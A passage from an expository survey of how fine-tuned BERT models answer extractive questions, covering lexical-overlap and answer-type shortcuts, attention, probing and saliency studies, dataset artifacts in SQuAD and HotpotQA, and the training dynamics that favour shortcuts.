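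In the SQuAD training set, d is usually close to zero. The researchers trained BERT-base on the full set, on only the 33,256 questions where the nearest shared word comes before the answer, and on only the 25,191 where it comes after. The table shows F1 on development questions.

| Training questions | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.8 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 90.1 |
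| Shared word before the answer | 88.3 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Shared word after the answer | 74.6 | 74.1 | 63.2 | 90.3 | 89.4 |

The model that had only seen shared words before the answer lost 2 points at d = −1 and 21 points at d = 1. Training only on examples with shared words after the answer reversed the pattern. A smaller training set can't explain this, because it should have lowered the scores on both sides of the answer. Selecting questions by position may also change what kinds of question the model sees, so position might not account for the whole difference.

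Even the model trained on all the data did worse when the nearest word shared with the question was farther from the answer. Its F1 was above 90 at distances of one and two words but only about 82 at three or more.

With full training, BERT-base had an F1 of 87.9 when the question and context shared at least one word and 67.1 when they shared none. This is the paper's most striking comparison, but it has the weakest support because only 15 questions shared no words with their context. Shinoda and colleagues themselves call a conclusion drawn from so few questions unreliable. Each of the 15 can change the average F1 by up to 6.7 points, so about three wrong answers could produce the entire gap.

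It is also unclear whether "context" here means the sentence or the whole passage. The researchers use c for the sentence when they define d, but for the context in the note to this comparison. The choice can change d. For the paraphrased question about the harbor, "the" is three words before 1911 in the same sentence, so d is −3. If the whole passage counts, the "The" that opens the next sentence comes right after 1911, so d is 1.

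### When shared words are good evidence

Overlap can be a useful clue, because a sentence that repeats the names and events in a question is more likely to be about them than one that doesn't. People skim for familiar words too. Overlap is enough to find the answer when the matching sentence describes the event in the question and has only one span that fits, as with the first question about the port.

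Questions that share few words with the passage may be harder for people too, so a model's lower score on them doesn't prove that it relies on a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) checked this by splitting SQuAD questions into two groups, for example by the number of words shared with the passage or by the distance from the answer to the nearest question word. They then compared each model's gap in exact match between the two groups with the gap for human annotators.

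The researchers tested seven features, and only answer length made a considerable difference to people. The models' gaps on shared words and distance are therefore unlikely to arise because some questions are harder for everyone. Among the fine-tuned models, BERT-base had the largest gaps on average. The researchers chose the dividing line for each feature to make the gap as large as possible, so the gap sizes reflect splits that are unfavorable to the models.

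A model that starts from word overlap still has to check who did what. "When did the rebels leave the port to the army?" has the same content words as the original question about the port, so the overlap shares for the two sentences stay at 75% and 25%. The rule would still return 1911, but the passage describes no such event.

Negation can make the wrong sentence match the question even better than the right one. Suppose the passage also said "The army did not leave the port to the rebels in 1909." English uses the form "leave" after "did" in questions and negative sentences, so the new sentence contains all four content words of the original question. The sentence with the answer has "left" instead and contains only three. The rule would choose 1909, even though the passage says the army didn't leave then.

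Questions about time order cause a different problem because they may name one event to ask about another. In "When did the army suffer another loss after it left the port to the rebels?", the words "army", "left", "port" and "rebels" all match the sentence about 1911, which only gives the starting point. The answer, 1913, is in a sentence that shares just one content word with the question. To find it, a model has to recognize that losing the railway was a loss and that it happened after the army left the port.

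## What the layers of a fine-tuned BERT compute

Changing a question or passage and watching the answer can show which rule a model's behavior fits, but not how the network computes the answer. Researchers have therefore also studied the attention between BERT's tokens and the vectors in its hidden layers.

### How attention could carry out the two rules

Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, which run the attention computation side by side with separate parameters. A head turns each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i puts on token j is

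weight(i, j) = exp(query_i · key_j / √d) / Σ_k exp(query_i · key_k / √d)

where d is the length of a query, 64 in BERT-base. Token i then receives the weighted average of all the value vectors.

This makes overlap easy to detect. Two copies of a word enter the network with the same token vector, so a head can learn to give a high weight when the query and key come from the same or similar words. In the question about the army and the port, "army" in the passage could attend to "army" in the question and receive information that it has a match. Later heads could pass that information to the nearest date.

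Type matching takes one more step. Suppose each passage token's vector contains a number t, which is 1 for dates and 0 for everything else, and a number w, which the token picks up from the question and which is 1 if the question word is "when". The output layer scores tokens with a dot product, so it can only add multiples of t and w. Since w is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax, and the model would favor dates just as strongly after "who". But each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately, and one unit in it could compute

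max(0, t + w − 1)

This is 1 for a date in a "when" question and 0 otherwise. BERT's units use a smoother function of similar shape. This invented construction shows that BERT could match types with a very simple computation, though a trained BERT may do it differently.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, tested how information gets from the question to the passage. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and then blocked attention in one direction at a time. Exact match fell only from 80.7% to 77.5% when question tokens could not attend to passage tokens, but it fell to 4.4% when passage tokens could not attend to question tokens. A model trained with the second block from the start reached 12.8%, so most of the loss was not due to adding the block after training.

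The output layer scores only passage tokens, so those tokens must receive information about the question. The experiment shows that BERT passes this information to them directly, but not whether it includes the question's whole meaning or little more than "when" and a few keywords. Cui and colleagues also compared seven kinds of question and found that much the same layers mattered for "when" questions as for the others.

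### Phases from early to late layers

In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) followed the token vectors from layer to layer in models fine-tuned on SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several places) and bAbI (a set of artificial reasoning tasks). They projected the vectors onto two dimensions to see which tokens lay close together.

They also trained five probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property from a trained network's vectors. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors probably contain information about that property. The probes predicted the type of a named entity, whether two phrases refer to the same thing, how two entities are related, what type of answer a question asks for, and whether a sentence is relevant to the question.

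One of their SQuAD examples asks, "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", and the answer is "detention". In an early layer, words about schools formed one cluster and names of countries another. In a middle layer, "detention" was in a cluster with "schools" and the countries that use it as a punishment. Later, the question's tokens were close to those of the sentence containing the answer, and in the last layer "detention" was separate from all the other tokens. The order was similar in the probes, where entity types became readable first, coreference and relations became readable later, and sentence relevance was easiest to read in the higher layers.

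A network that used only the two shortcuts could also go through this sequence, which resembles careful reading, because it too would have to recognize entities, find the sentence most like the question and separate one candidate from the rest. Van Aken and colleagues note that word matching and entity resolution are enough to answer the detention question. For SQuAD, they counted the sentence containing the answer as the relevant one, and a probe could often recognize that sentence from the words it shares with the question.

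The probe for question type is the closest to type matching. From the fifth layer on, it was more accurate on the model fine-tuned on SQuAD than on BERT without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bAbI had the opposite effect, probably because the model can find the answers there from sentence patterns without using the question type. SQuAD training therefore seems to make BERT represent the expected answer type more clearly. This is consistent with type matching, but a model that understood the whole question would also need the answer type.

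When the model was wrong, the token vectors followed one of two patterns. If the model was fairly confident, the vectors went through the same phases as for a correct answer, but centered on the wrong candidate. In one example, the model chose "lectures", and the question's tokens had already moved toward the wrong sentence in earlier layers. If the model's confidence was low, most tokens stayed in a single cluster and no candidate stood out. We'd expect the first pattern if the model had chosen a distractor because of its lexical overlap with the question, though the researchers didn't test for that.

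### What fine-tuning adds and what probes miss

If BERT learned to answer questions by understanding them better, we might expect probes for grammar and meaning to improve after fine-tuning. *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021) checked this with edge probes, which receive only the vectors of one or two spans, not the rest of the sentence. If a probe labels "Met" as a noun in "the Met is closing soon", it must be relying on context that BERT has already put into the word's vector, or on something the probe learned about the word from its own training data.

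The table gives the probes' F1 scores. "Semantic roles" means who did what to whom. The last row gives the scores of a rule that uses no vectors. It repeats the label an example had in the probe's training data, and guesses according to label frequencies if the example is new.

| Source of the prediction | Semantic roles | Coreference | Parts of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before fine-tuning | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
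| After fine-tuning on SQuAD | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| After SQuAD with random answers | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| Memorized labels | 44.5 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning on SQuAD improved none of the four scores. Training on random noun phrases as answers cut the model's F1 on SQuAD from 81.9 to 7.4 but lowered its coreference probe score by only about two points. Question answering may not need the knowledge being probed, or BERT may already have had enough of it.

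The researchers then tested Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference. They removed the questions that a combination of overlap and type matching could answer, and those that a model still answered after they replaced the pronouns with random strings. On the remaining questions, a fully fine-tuned BERT-base reached 38.4 F1, while a version with only the output layer trained reached 6.8. Yet the two scored similarly on the coreference probe, with 83.1 for the fully fine-tuned model and 81.7 for the other.

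One reason is that the memorized labels came within about three points of BERT on coreference. The probe could therefore score well by using shortcuts in its data, and better vectors could add little to its score. About 78% of the test pairs were also negative, meaning that the two phrases did not refer to the same thing. On the positive pairs alone, the best fine-tuned model beat the original BERT by 13.3 points, compared with 1.9 points across all pairs.

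Even a probe without this problem shows only that information is present. A vector could encode that "1911" is a date without the output layer using it. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) left probes out of *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, their study of BERT models that rank search results, because probes give only correlational evidence.

### Which words the answer is sensitive to

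Integrated gradients, a saliency method, estimates how strongly a model's output responds to each word. It moves the word's vector in small steps from a blank baseline to its real value and adds up the gradients of the output along the way. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to every layer of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD and examines the five most important passage words in each layer.

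The share of these words that also occur in the question fell from 22.9% in the first layer to 12.0% in the last, while the share from the answer rose from 27.0% to 34.6%. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) reports a similar shift, from passage words related to the question's keywords to the words of the answer.

For "how much" and "how many" questions, Ramnath and colleagues also measured what share of the numbers in the passage were among the five most important words. The share was 5.6% in the first layer and 17.7% in the second-to-last. In a question about how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos had made, the later layers gave high importance to "four" and "second" as well as to the answer, "eight". The vectors for "four" and "eight" stayed close together through all 12 layers, and the researchers couldn't find the layer where the model told them apart.

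This suggests that BERT first narrows the passage to candidates of the right type, then compares them in its later layers. But type matching isn't the whole rule, because the model still got 87.4% of these questions exactly right.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, doubted that integrated gradients work well here, partly because a blank vector may be a poor baseline for a word. Deleting words can also be misleading, because a model given only the answer will still choose it, even if it used the other words when they were present.

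Their own method trains a small network to read BERT's vectors up to a given layer and decide which input words to replace with a neutral vector. The network must replace as many words as possible while keeping BERT's output nearly the same. They applied it to a BERT-large model and the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage names a practice site and a hotel for each team.

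Averaged over the layers, the method kept the question, the word "practice" or "practiced" in both sentences, and every place that could be the answer. It could discard the Broncos' hotel, the Santa Clara Marriott, only after 13 to 16 of the 24 layers. A model relying on lexical overlap and type matching would need the words it kept, but a careful reader would need them too.

### Tests of coreference and comparison

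A more direct test is to decide in advance what steps a good reader has to take, then change the passage or question so that those steps lead to a different answer. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein did this in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) for two skills, comparing two values and working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. Before either, the reader has to interpret the question and find the people or things it mentions in the passage.

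One comparison question asks which of two films came out earlier, and the passage gives their release years as 2003 and 1932. Replacing "earlier" with "later" reverses the answer. For coreference, the researchers edited 100 passages by hand, adding a sentence that made someone else the answer but keeping the old answer in the passage. They tested four sizes of BERT, as well as RoBERTa-large, a related model trained differently. The table gives F1 scores. In the last column, the question uses a comparison word that was not in the training data.

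| Model | Coreference, original | Coreference, changed | Comparison, original | Comparison, changed | Comparison, new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

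All the models except BERT-small handled the reversed comparisons well, so their answers must have depended on the comparison word. But with new comparison words, BERT-base scored only 58.1, not far above guessing between two films. It seems to have learned how to handle particular words such as "earlier" more than how to compare dates in general.

BERT-base lost more than half its score on the coreference test. The models weren't reliably following the chain of references, but the test doesn't show what rule they used instead. They must have used more than the simplest form of the two shortcuts, because a program that picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question, and then an entity of the expected type, scored 21.5 F1 on the coreference data, while BERT-small scored 50.9.

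The researchers also checked whether saliency scores were consistent with these results. When a model answered both versions of a comparison question correctly, "earlier" should have had a higher score than unrelated words. Integrated gradients matched this expectation in 86.3% of cases for BERT-small and 33.8% for RoBERTa-large. Occlusion, which masks one word at a time and measures the change in the output, matched it in 16.3% and 67.0%, respectively. The two methods rank the weakest and strongest models in opposite order, so a saliency score on its own is poor evidence of how a model reasons.

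### The search for a type-matching circuit

Researchers can show that an answer depends on a word by changing that word in the input. To show that the network uses particular internal information, they have to change that information and see whether the output changes. With enough such experiments, they can sometimes isolate a circuit, a set of components that carry out one computation.

The nearest example of word matching comes from a model that ranks search results. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, used path patching to study a 12-layer BERT-type network. They ran it on two documents that differed only in an added word, such as a second "Quebec" for a query about Quebec. They then copied one attention head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the relevance score changed.

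They found early-layer heads that attend most strongly to copies of the same word and more weakly to similar words. These heads pass their signal to four heads near the end of the network that have a large effect on the score. Vast and colleagues found comparable matching heads in three BERT-based rankers. These matched identical words in the early and middle layers and, in the last layers, words with similar meanings in context.

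Finding these heads in a ranking model doesn't show how a question-answering BERT uses overlap, because a ranking model gives each document one score and doesn't have to choose between two dates. Lu and colleagues also left out the feed-forward networks, which could be where a model combines the information that a phrase is a date with the information that the answer should be one.

No published study appears to isolate a type-matching circuit in BERT. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looks for circuits in large language models instead. A test on BERT could start with one passage and two questions that are identical except that one uses "when" and the other "who". Researchers would copy the outputs of single heads and feed-forward units from one run into the other until they found the ones that change the answer from a date to a person. They would then have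 to check that those components have the same effect in other passages, regardless of the rest of the question.

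## Why benchmark questions can be answered without the intended reasoning

BERT's layers could carry out type matching and lexical overlap, and these rules are useful because many benchmark questions are easy to answer with them. This is partly due to how people wrote the questions.

### Questions written from the passage

The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions saw one Wikipedia paragraph at a time. They earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest answer to each. A worker who wrote all five spent about 48 seconds on each question and earned about 12 cents for it.

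Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent copying. They put a reminder above every paragraph to avoid its words and phrases, and they blocked copying and pasting on the website. This had some effect, as they found that every question in a sample of 192 differed in wording or grammar from the text that answers it. But much of the wording could stay the same. One worker asked what the Rankine cycle is sometimes called, where the passage has "sometimes referred to as a practical Carnot cycle". The worker changed the verb but kept "Rankine cycle" and "sometimes".

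Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* that crowd workers' incentives encouraged them to write questions by closely paraphrasing part of the paragraph and replacing a noun phrase with a question word. For example, "The bridge opened in 1911" becomes "When did the bridge open?", which keeps the content words "bridge" and "open".

The same procedure explains the lack of rival candidates. A worker who turns a sentence about a bridge into a question has no reason to check whether the paragraph contains a second date, and the procedure did not include such a check. The paragraphs are also short, averaging about 150 tokens and five sentences in the development set.

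In Natural Questions, a dataset of 300,000 questions from Google's search logs, the questions came before the passages. The people who typed them wanted to know the answer and had no passage in front of them. A crowdworker then looked through a Wikipedia page for a long answer, such as a paragraph, and a short answer. Gardner and colleagues list using such questions as one way to reduce lexical overlap.

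But search questions don't add rival candidates to a passage. The worker picks the passage because it answers the question, and so has already done much of the narrowing down before a model sees it.

### How much a model can answer from part of the input

One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains a single date, November 2014. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* reports that BiDAF gave this date both for the full question and for the word "when" alone.

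Across the whole development set, BiDAF's F1 was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with only the first four tokens, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with the first. The sentence that shared the most words with the question contained the answer for 76.3% of questions. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others.

The researchers also read 60 SQuAD questions to see how many had only one candidate answer. They took 30 from a hard group, where BiDAF got nothing right from the first two tokens and the answer was outside the most similar sentence, and 30 from the rest. They found a single candidate in three of the hard questions and seven of the easier ones. Weighted by the size of the two groups, that is about 21% of SQuAD questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that questions with only one candidate answer are a minority.

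Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, described SQuAD as designed with unusual care. They tested QANet on it with the information in either the question or the passage removed. They removed the question by assigning questions to passages at random, and the passage by scattering the answers to its questions among random words. QANet's F1 was 79.1 on the normal data, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question.

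QANet's low passage-only score on SQuAD is limited evidence that the dataset requires reading the question, because no model given only the passage could score high. SQuAD has about 4.6 questions for each of its 23,215 paragraphs. If the questions on a paragraph all have different answers, a model that doesn't see them can get at most one right, which limits exact match to about 22%. QANet reached 10.9%, about half that limit.

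Testing models on the question alone or the passage alone also fails to detect type matching and lexical overlap, because both shortcuts need the passage and part of the question. Type matching uses the question word, and lexical overlap uses the content words. A dataset can therefore be hard for question-only and passage-only models and still be answerable with either shortcut.

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues measured the rules more directly in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020), which proposes a training method to counteract them. They trained separate models on restricted inputs. The table gives the percentage of training questions each model answered correctly.

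| Dataset | Question word and passage | Passage without question | Most similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 8.8 | 51.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 56.5 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 51.0 |

On SQuAD, a model scored about nine points higher when given the question word than when given no question. This gain is an average over all question words, and it is probably larger for "when" and "who" than for "what".

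The last column overstates the overlap shortcut, because Wu and colleagues chose the most similar sentence with a neural network that compares meanings, not by counting shared words. Finding the answer within that sentence could also take some careful reading. The 51.9% for SQuAD is better understood as the share of questions answerable from one well-chosen sentence.

Natural Questions did worst in the first two columns, although its questions came from real searches. This is probably because workers chose each of its paragraphs to answer one search, whereas each SQuAD paragraph is used for several questions with different answers. The most prominent date or name in a Natural Questions paragraph is therefore more likely to be the answer.

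NewsQA did best. Its question writers saw only a headline and a summary, and other workers then looked for the answers in the full articles, which average about 700 words. Both choices make the shortcuts harder to use.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found a similar contrast with BERT-base. They fine-tuned a model on the complete questions in each of five datasets, then tested it with shortened ones. The table shows the F1 scores.

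| Dataset | No question | First word | First half | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

Given only the first word of each question, BERT kept 68% of its score on Natural Questions but 30% on SQuAD 2.0. When it was given no question at all, its SQuAD 2.0 score rose to 49.5. This could happen without BERT finding more answers, because about half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and a model gets credit for those whenever it declines to answer.

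Sen and Saffari also wrote a program with no training on question answering. It used a named-entity recognizer to return the first date in the passage for "when" questions, the first person for "who" and the first place for "where". For "what" questions, it returned the first organization, event or work of art. The program scored 35.9 F1 on Natural Questions, nearly half of BERT's score, and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0.

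The SQuAD figure is probably inflated. A version of the program that returned the first person for every question scored 26.7, although people make up only 12.9% of the answers in the original SQuAD development set. The program probably returned nothing when it found no person, and got credit if the question was unanswerable.

### Passages with the words out of order

Shortened questions show how little of the question a model may need. To find out how little of the passage it needs, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, removed information from the input that a particular reading skill would require. Suppose x is a question with its passage, y the correct answer, f a model and σ a change that removes what the skill depends on. If

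f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y

then they call the question solvable without that skill. One successful model is enough to establish this. A failure establishes much less, because a different model might still have managed.

They applied 12 such changes to ten datasets and tested BERT-large on them. The table shows F1 on SQuAD 1.1 for some of the changes. The middle column gives scores for BERT trained on normal data, and the last column gives scores for BERT trained on data with the same change.

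| What BERT received | Normal training | Training with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input | 91.5 | |
| Passage without pronouns | 91.2 | |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | |
| Only the passage's content words | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Only the most similar sentences | 68.5 | |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| All words in the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 |
| Codes instead of words | | 61.2 |

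In the test with codes, the researchers replaced every word in the question and passage with a label made of its part of speech and a number, such as "noun27". A word kept the same number throughout a passage, but the numbering changed between passages, so the labels had no fixed meaning. BERT could still tell which words in the question and passage matched, and this lexical overlap was enough for an F1 of 61.2.

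The shuffling left some word order in place. To keep the answer in one piece, the researchers cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments. If the answer was four words long, the words within each four-word segment stayed in their original order.

The score of 82.4 after shuffling the words within each sentence makes it unlikely that most SQuAD questions test grammar. Word order usually determines who did what to whom in English, but most of the questions could be answered without much of it.

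The researchers checked by hand 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly on the normal text. When the words were shuffled within sentences, they could still find reasonable grounds for the answer in 70% of cases, about the same as BERT's 70.5%, so the questions seem to be easy for people too. When the whole passage was shuffled, they could find such grounds in 40% of cases, compared with 53.3% for BERT. BERT may have used patterns there that people don't notice, but 20 questions are too few to be sure.

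Sen and Saffari also shuffled the order of sentences. BERT-base lost only five points on SQuAD 2.0 but 20 on TriviaQA, where the passages are about six times as long. When they trained BERT on SQuAD with 90% of the answers replaced by random strings, it still had an F1 of 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 with correct training data. They take this as a sign that some questions are trivial. However, the remaining 10% gave BERT thousands of correct examples, so it could have learned more than a trivial rule from them.

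### Questions meant to need two steps

A natural response is to write questions that combine facts from different places. HotpotQA does this with pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and its standard test adds eight more paragraphs that share words with the question.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) presents a BERT model that can't combine information from different paragraphs. It reads each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer, and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This model reached 67.1 F1, less than three points below the best published system at the time.

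One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without the paragraph about the reserve. This is also type matching, but the reader looks for an animal instead of a date.

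Min and colleagues sorted 100 of these linked questions by hand. They judged that 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, mostly because only one candidate was of the right type. For 26, part of the question was enough to find the answer, and eight had only one step. The remaining four had faulty answers. When the researchers kept only five tokens of each question, starting from the question word, their model still reached 52.1 F1 on the dataset.

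Questions that compare two dates were much harder to answer from a single paragraph. To answer "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", a model needs both birth dates, which are in different paragraphs. On comparison questions that require both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model scored 54.5 F1, close to chance.

A model may skip steps even when a question requires both dates. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, tested this with the HieraDate dataset. Alongside a question such as which of two people lived longer, HieraDate includes questions about the four dates of birth and death, the two ages at death and which age is greater. It also includes a reversed version of the main question, about who had the shorter life.

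After fine-tuning on HieraDate, NumNet+, a model designed for questions with numbers, got 95.1% of the main questions, 96.4% of the dates and 94.9% of the reversed questions exactly right. But its F1 was only 36.0 on the ages, which it had to work out by subtracting one full date from another.

Most of the main questions only ask who was born or died first, so they require no subtraction. On the questions that do require ages, NumNet+ had an F1 of 81.6, far above its score on the ages themselves. It must often have found the right person without working out the exact ages.

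NumNet+ may not have used a shortcut. When Ho and colleagues reduced the dates to years, it got 94.4% of the subtractions right. It may have compared approximate lifespans in years, which is sensible if one person lived decades longer. We can't tell from the main score whether it did that or used some cue in the data.

### Solvable by a shortcut or solved by one

Most of these results show that questions are solvable by a shortcut, not that BERT solves them that way.

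In a human test by Min and colleagues, one group read all ten HotpotQA paragraphs for each question and reached 87.4 F1. Another group read only nine, without one of the two paragraphs the question was written for, and reached 82.1. The second score shows that people can answer many of the questions without the missing paragraph, but not that the first group ignored it. They could have used both paragraphs and still given the same answers.

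Giving shortened questions to a model trained on full ones shows what that model can do with partial input, but not what it does with the rest of the question when it has it. *STARC* (2020) is careful about this distinction when discussing RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. RoBERTa could guess nearly half the answers without the passage, but the paper concludes only that 22% of its performance "could in principle" come from patterns in the questions and answers.

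To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need test cases where the shortcut and the intended reasoning give different answers. A model that relies on the shortcut should make the errors the shortcut would produce, and make fewer of them on similar questions where the two agree. When a passage contains only one date, researchers can add a second date or change the question so that the original date no longer answers it, as in the experiments with several dates and the question about Tuvalu. These tests show only the model's general tendency. To show that the shortcut produced a particular correct answer, researchers would have to intervene inside the network.

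Min and colleagues ran a test of this kind on HotpotQA. They kept the questions and the two original paragraphs but replaced the eight distractors with ones chosen to mislead their model. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, and to 40.7 when the new distractors also had to be about the same type of thing as the original paragraphs. The model had evidently relied on the old distractors being easy to rule out. The size of the drop is a worst case, since the new distractors were tailored to this particular model.

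Retraining the model on distractors chosen in the same way brought its score back up to 60.1 F1, or 58.4 when the distractors had matching types, even though it still couldn't combine paragraphs. The harder distractors had exposed the shortcuts the original model relied on, but they hadn't made the questions require two steps of reasoning.

### Whether picking the only date is a mistake

Picking the only date in a passage is arguably a valid way to answer a "when" question in SQuAD 1.1, because the rules guarantee that the passage contains the answer. Such a question calls for a date or time, and if the passage has just one, it has to be the answer. A person taking the test could correctly reason the same way. The guarantee is fairly reliable, since only 2.6% of questions were marked unanswerable by at least one of the additional crowdworkers.

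Sugawara and colleagues argue that not every question has to require every reading skill. A question that calls for complex reasoning, such as logic, may only require the reader to identify the sentence containing the answer, without understanding it precisely.

Gardner and colleagues start from the idea that anyone who can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They then give an example in which a passage contains only one year, so a model can answer a "What year" question without using the rest of the question. A correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the passage.

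They also trace most such shortcuts to the test's guarantee that each passage contains the answer. Suppose a search system finds one passage for each of 100 "when" questions. Each passage contains one date, but only 60 contain the answer. A model that always picks the date will give 40 wrong answers, where a careful reader would decline to answer.

So picking the only date is reasonable under SQuAD 1.1's rules, which guarantee that the passage contains the answer, but becomes an error when a model keeps doing it without that guarantee. This defense applies only when there is a single candidate, which the hand check found in roughly a fifth of SQuAD questions. If a passage has two dates, the guarantee means only that one of them is right, and choosing the one nearest to the question's words is a guess.

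## Why training finds the shortcut before the reasoning

When a shortcut and careful reading both lead to the correct answer, either can bring the loss for that question close to zero. Which one a model learns depends on how quickly training finds each and how much loss remains after it finds the first.

Shortcut learning still affects models in use. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, report that SQuAD remains the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face. The models they tested relied on shortcuts such as words shared with the question and the distance between the answer and the question's words.

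### The loss that remains once a shortcut works

Lewis and Fan think the loss function is partly responsible, though their claim is stronger than the arithmetic supports. They argue that the loss saturates once a simple cue makes the correct answer likely, so the example gives "no incentive for further learning".

BERT scores the start and end of an answer separately, but one score per answer is enough here. If the model gives the correct answer probability p_c, the loss is −log p_c, and its gradient with respect to that answer's score is p_c − 1, as with BERT's start scores. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct score by an amount proportional to 1 − p_c.

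Suppose a model has learned only to prefer dates as answers to "when" questions, and gives dates a total probability of 0.95. If the passage has two dates, each gets 0.475.

| | One date | Two dates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct date | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Push on the correct date's score | 0.05 | 0.525 |

To see what the push would teach the model, suppose the score of each span is

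s = w × type + v × context

where "type" is 1 for every date, "context" is 1 only for the date that fits the rest of the question, and both are 0 otherwise. The push on w is 1 minus the total probability of all dates, which is 0.05 in both passages. The push on v is 1 − p_c, or 0.525 in the passage with two dates. A question with two dates therefore has little more to teach the model about preferring dates, but a lot to teach it about using the rest of the question.

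Training averages over many questions. If 10% of them have two dates, those questions contribute an average push on v of 0.1 × 0.525, or about 0.053. If 90% have two dates, they contribute 0.473, nine times as much. The push shrinks as two-date questions become rarer, but even at 10% it is slightly larger than the push from one-date questions, which is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045.

The incentive nearly vanishes only when every passage has one date, as in Lewis and Fan's biased training sets. The average push on v is then 0.05, and it falls to 0.01 once the model gives the date a probability of 0.99.

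The ninefold difference probably overstates the effect on a real model. Researchers usually train BERT with a version of Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, so a parameter with small gradients can still change quickly. With one question per step, and ignoring the small effect of one-date questions, Adam reduces the difference from ninefold to about threefold. Larger batches reduce it further.

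### Why the easier feature comes first

The calculation so far starts from a model that already prefers dates. But at the start of training, when all spans have about the same probability, w and v get almost the same gradient, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the model learns about dates first.

A likely reason is that some features are easier to read from the network's vectors than others. Suppose "context" is 0.2 for the correct date instead of 1, because BERT's vectors only faintly reflect that "graduate" and "received his master's degree" are related. Each training step then changes v 0.2 times as much, and each change in v moves the score 0.2 times as much, so context's contribution to the score grows 25 times more slowly than type's. By the time context contributes much to the score, the date rule has already removed most of the loss from the one-date questions.

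*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a related effect, in which a network's most frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it in terms of a feature's strength. If s_i is the strength of feature i, and z_j is the network's response to feature j at the end of training, then feature i starves feature j when

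dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

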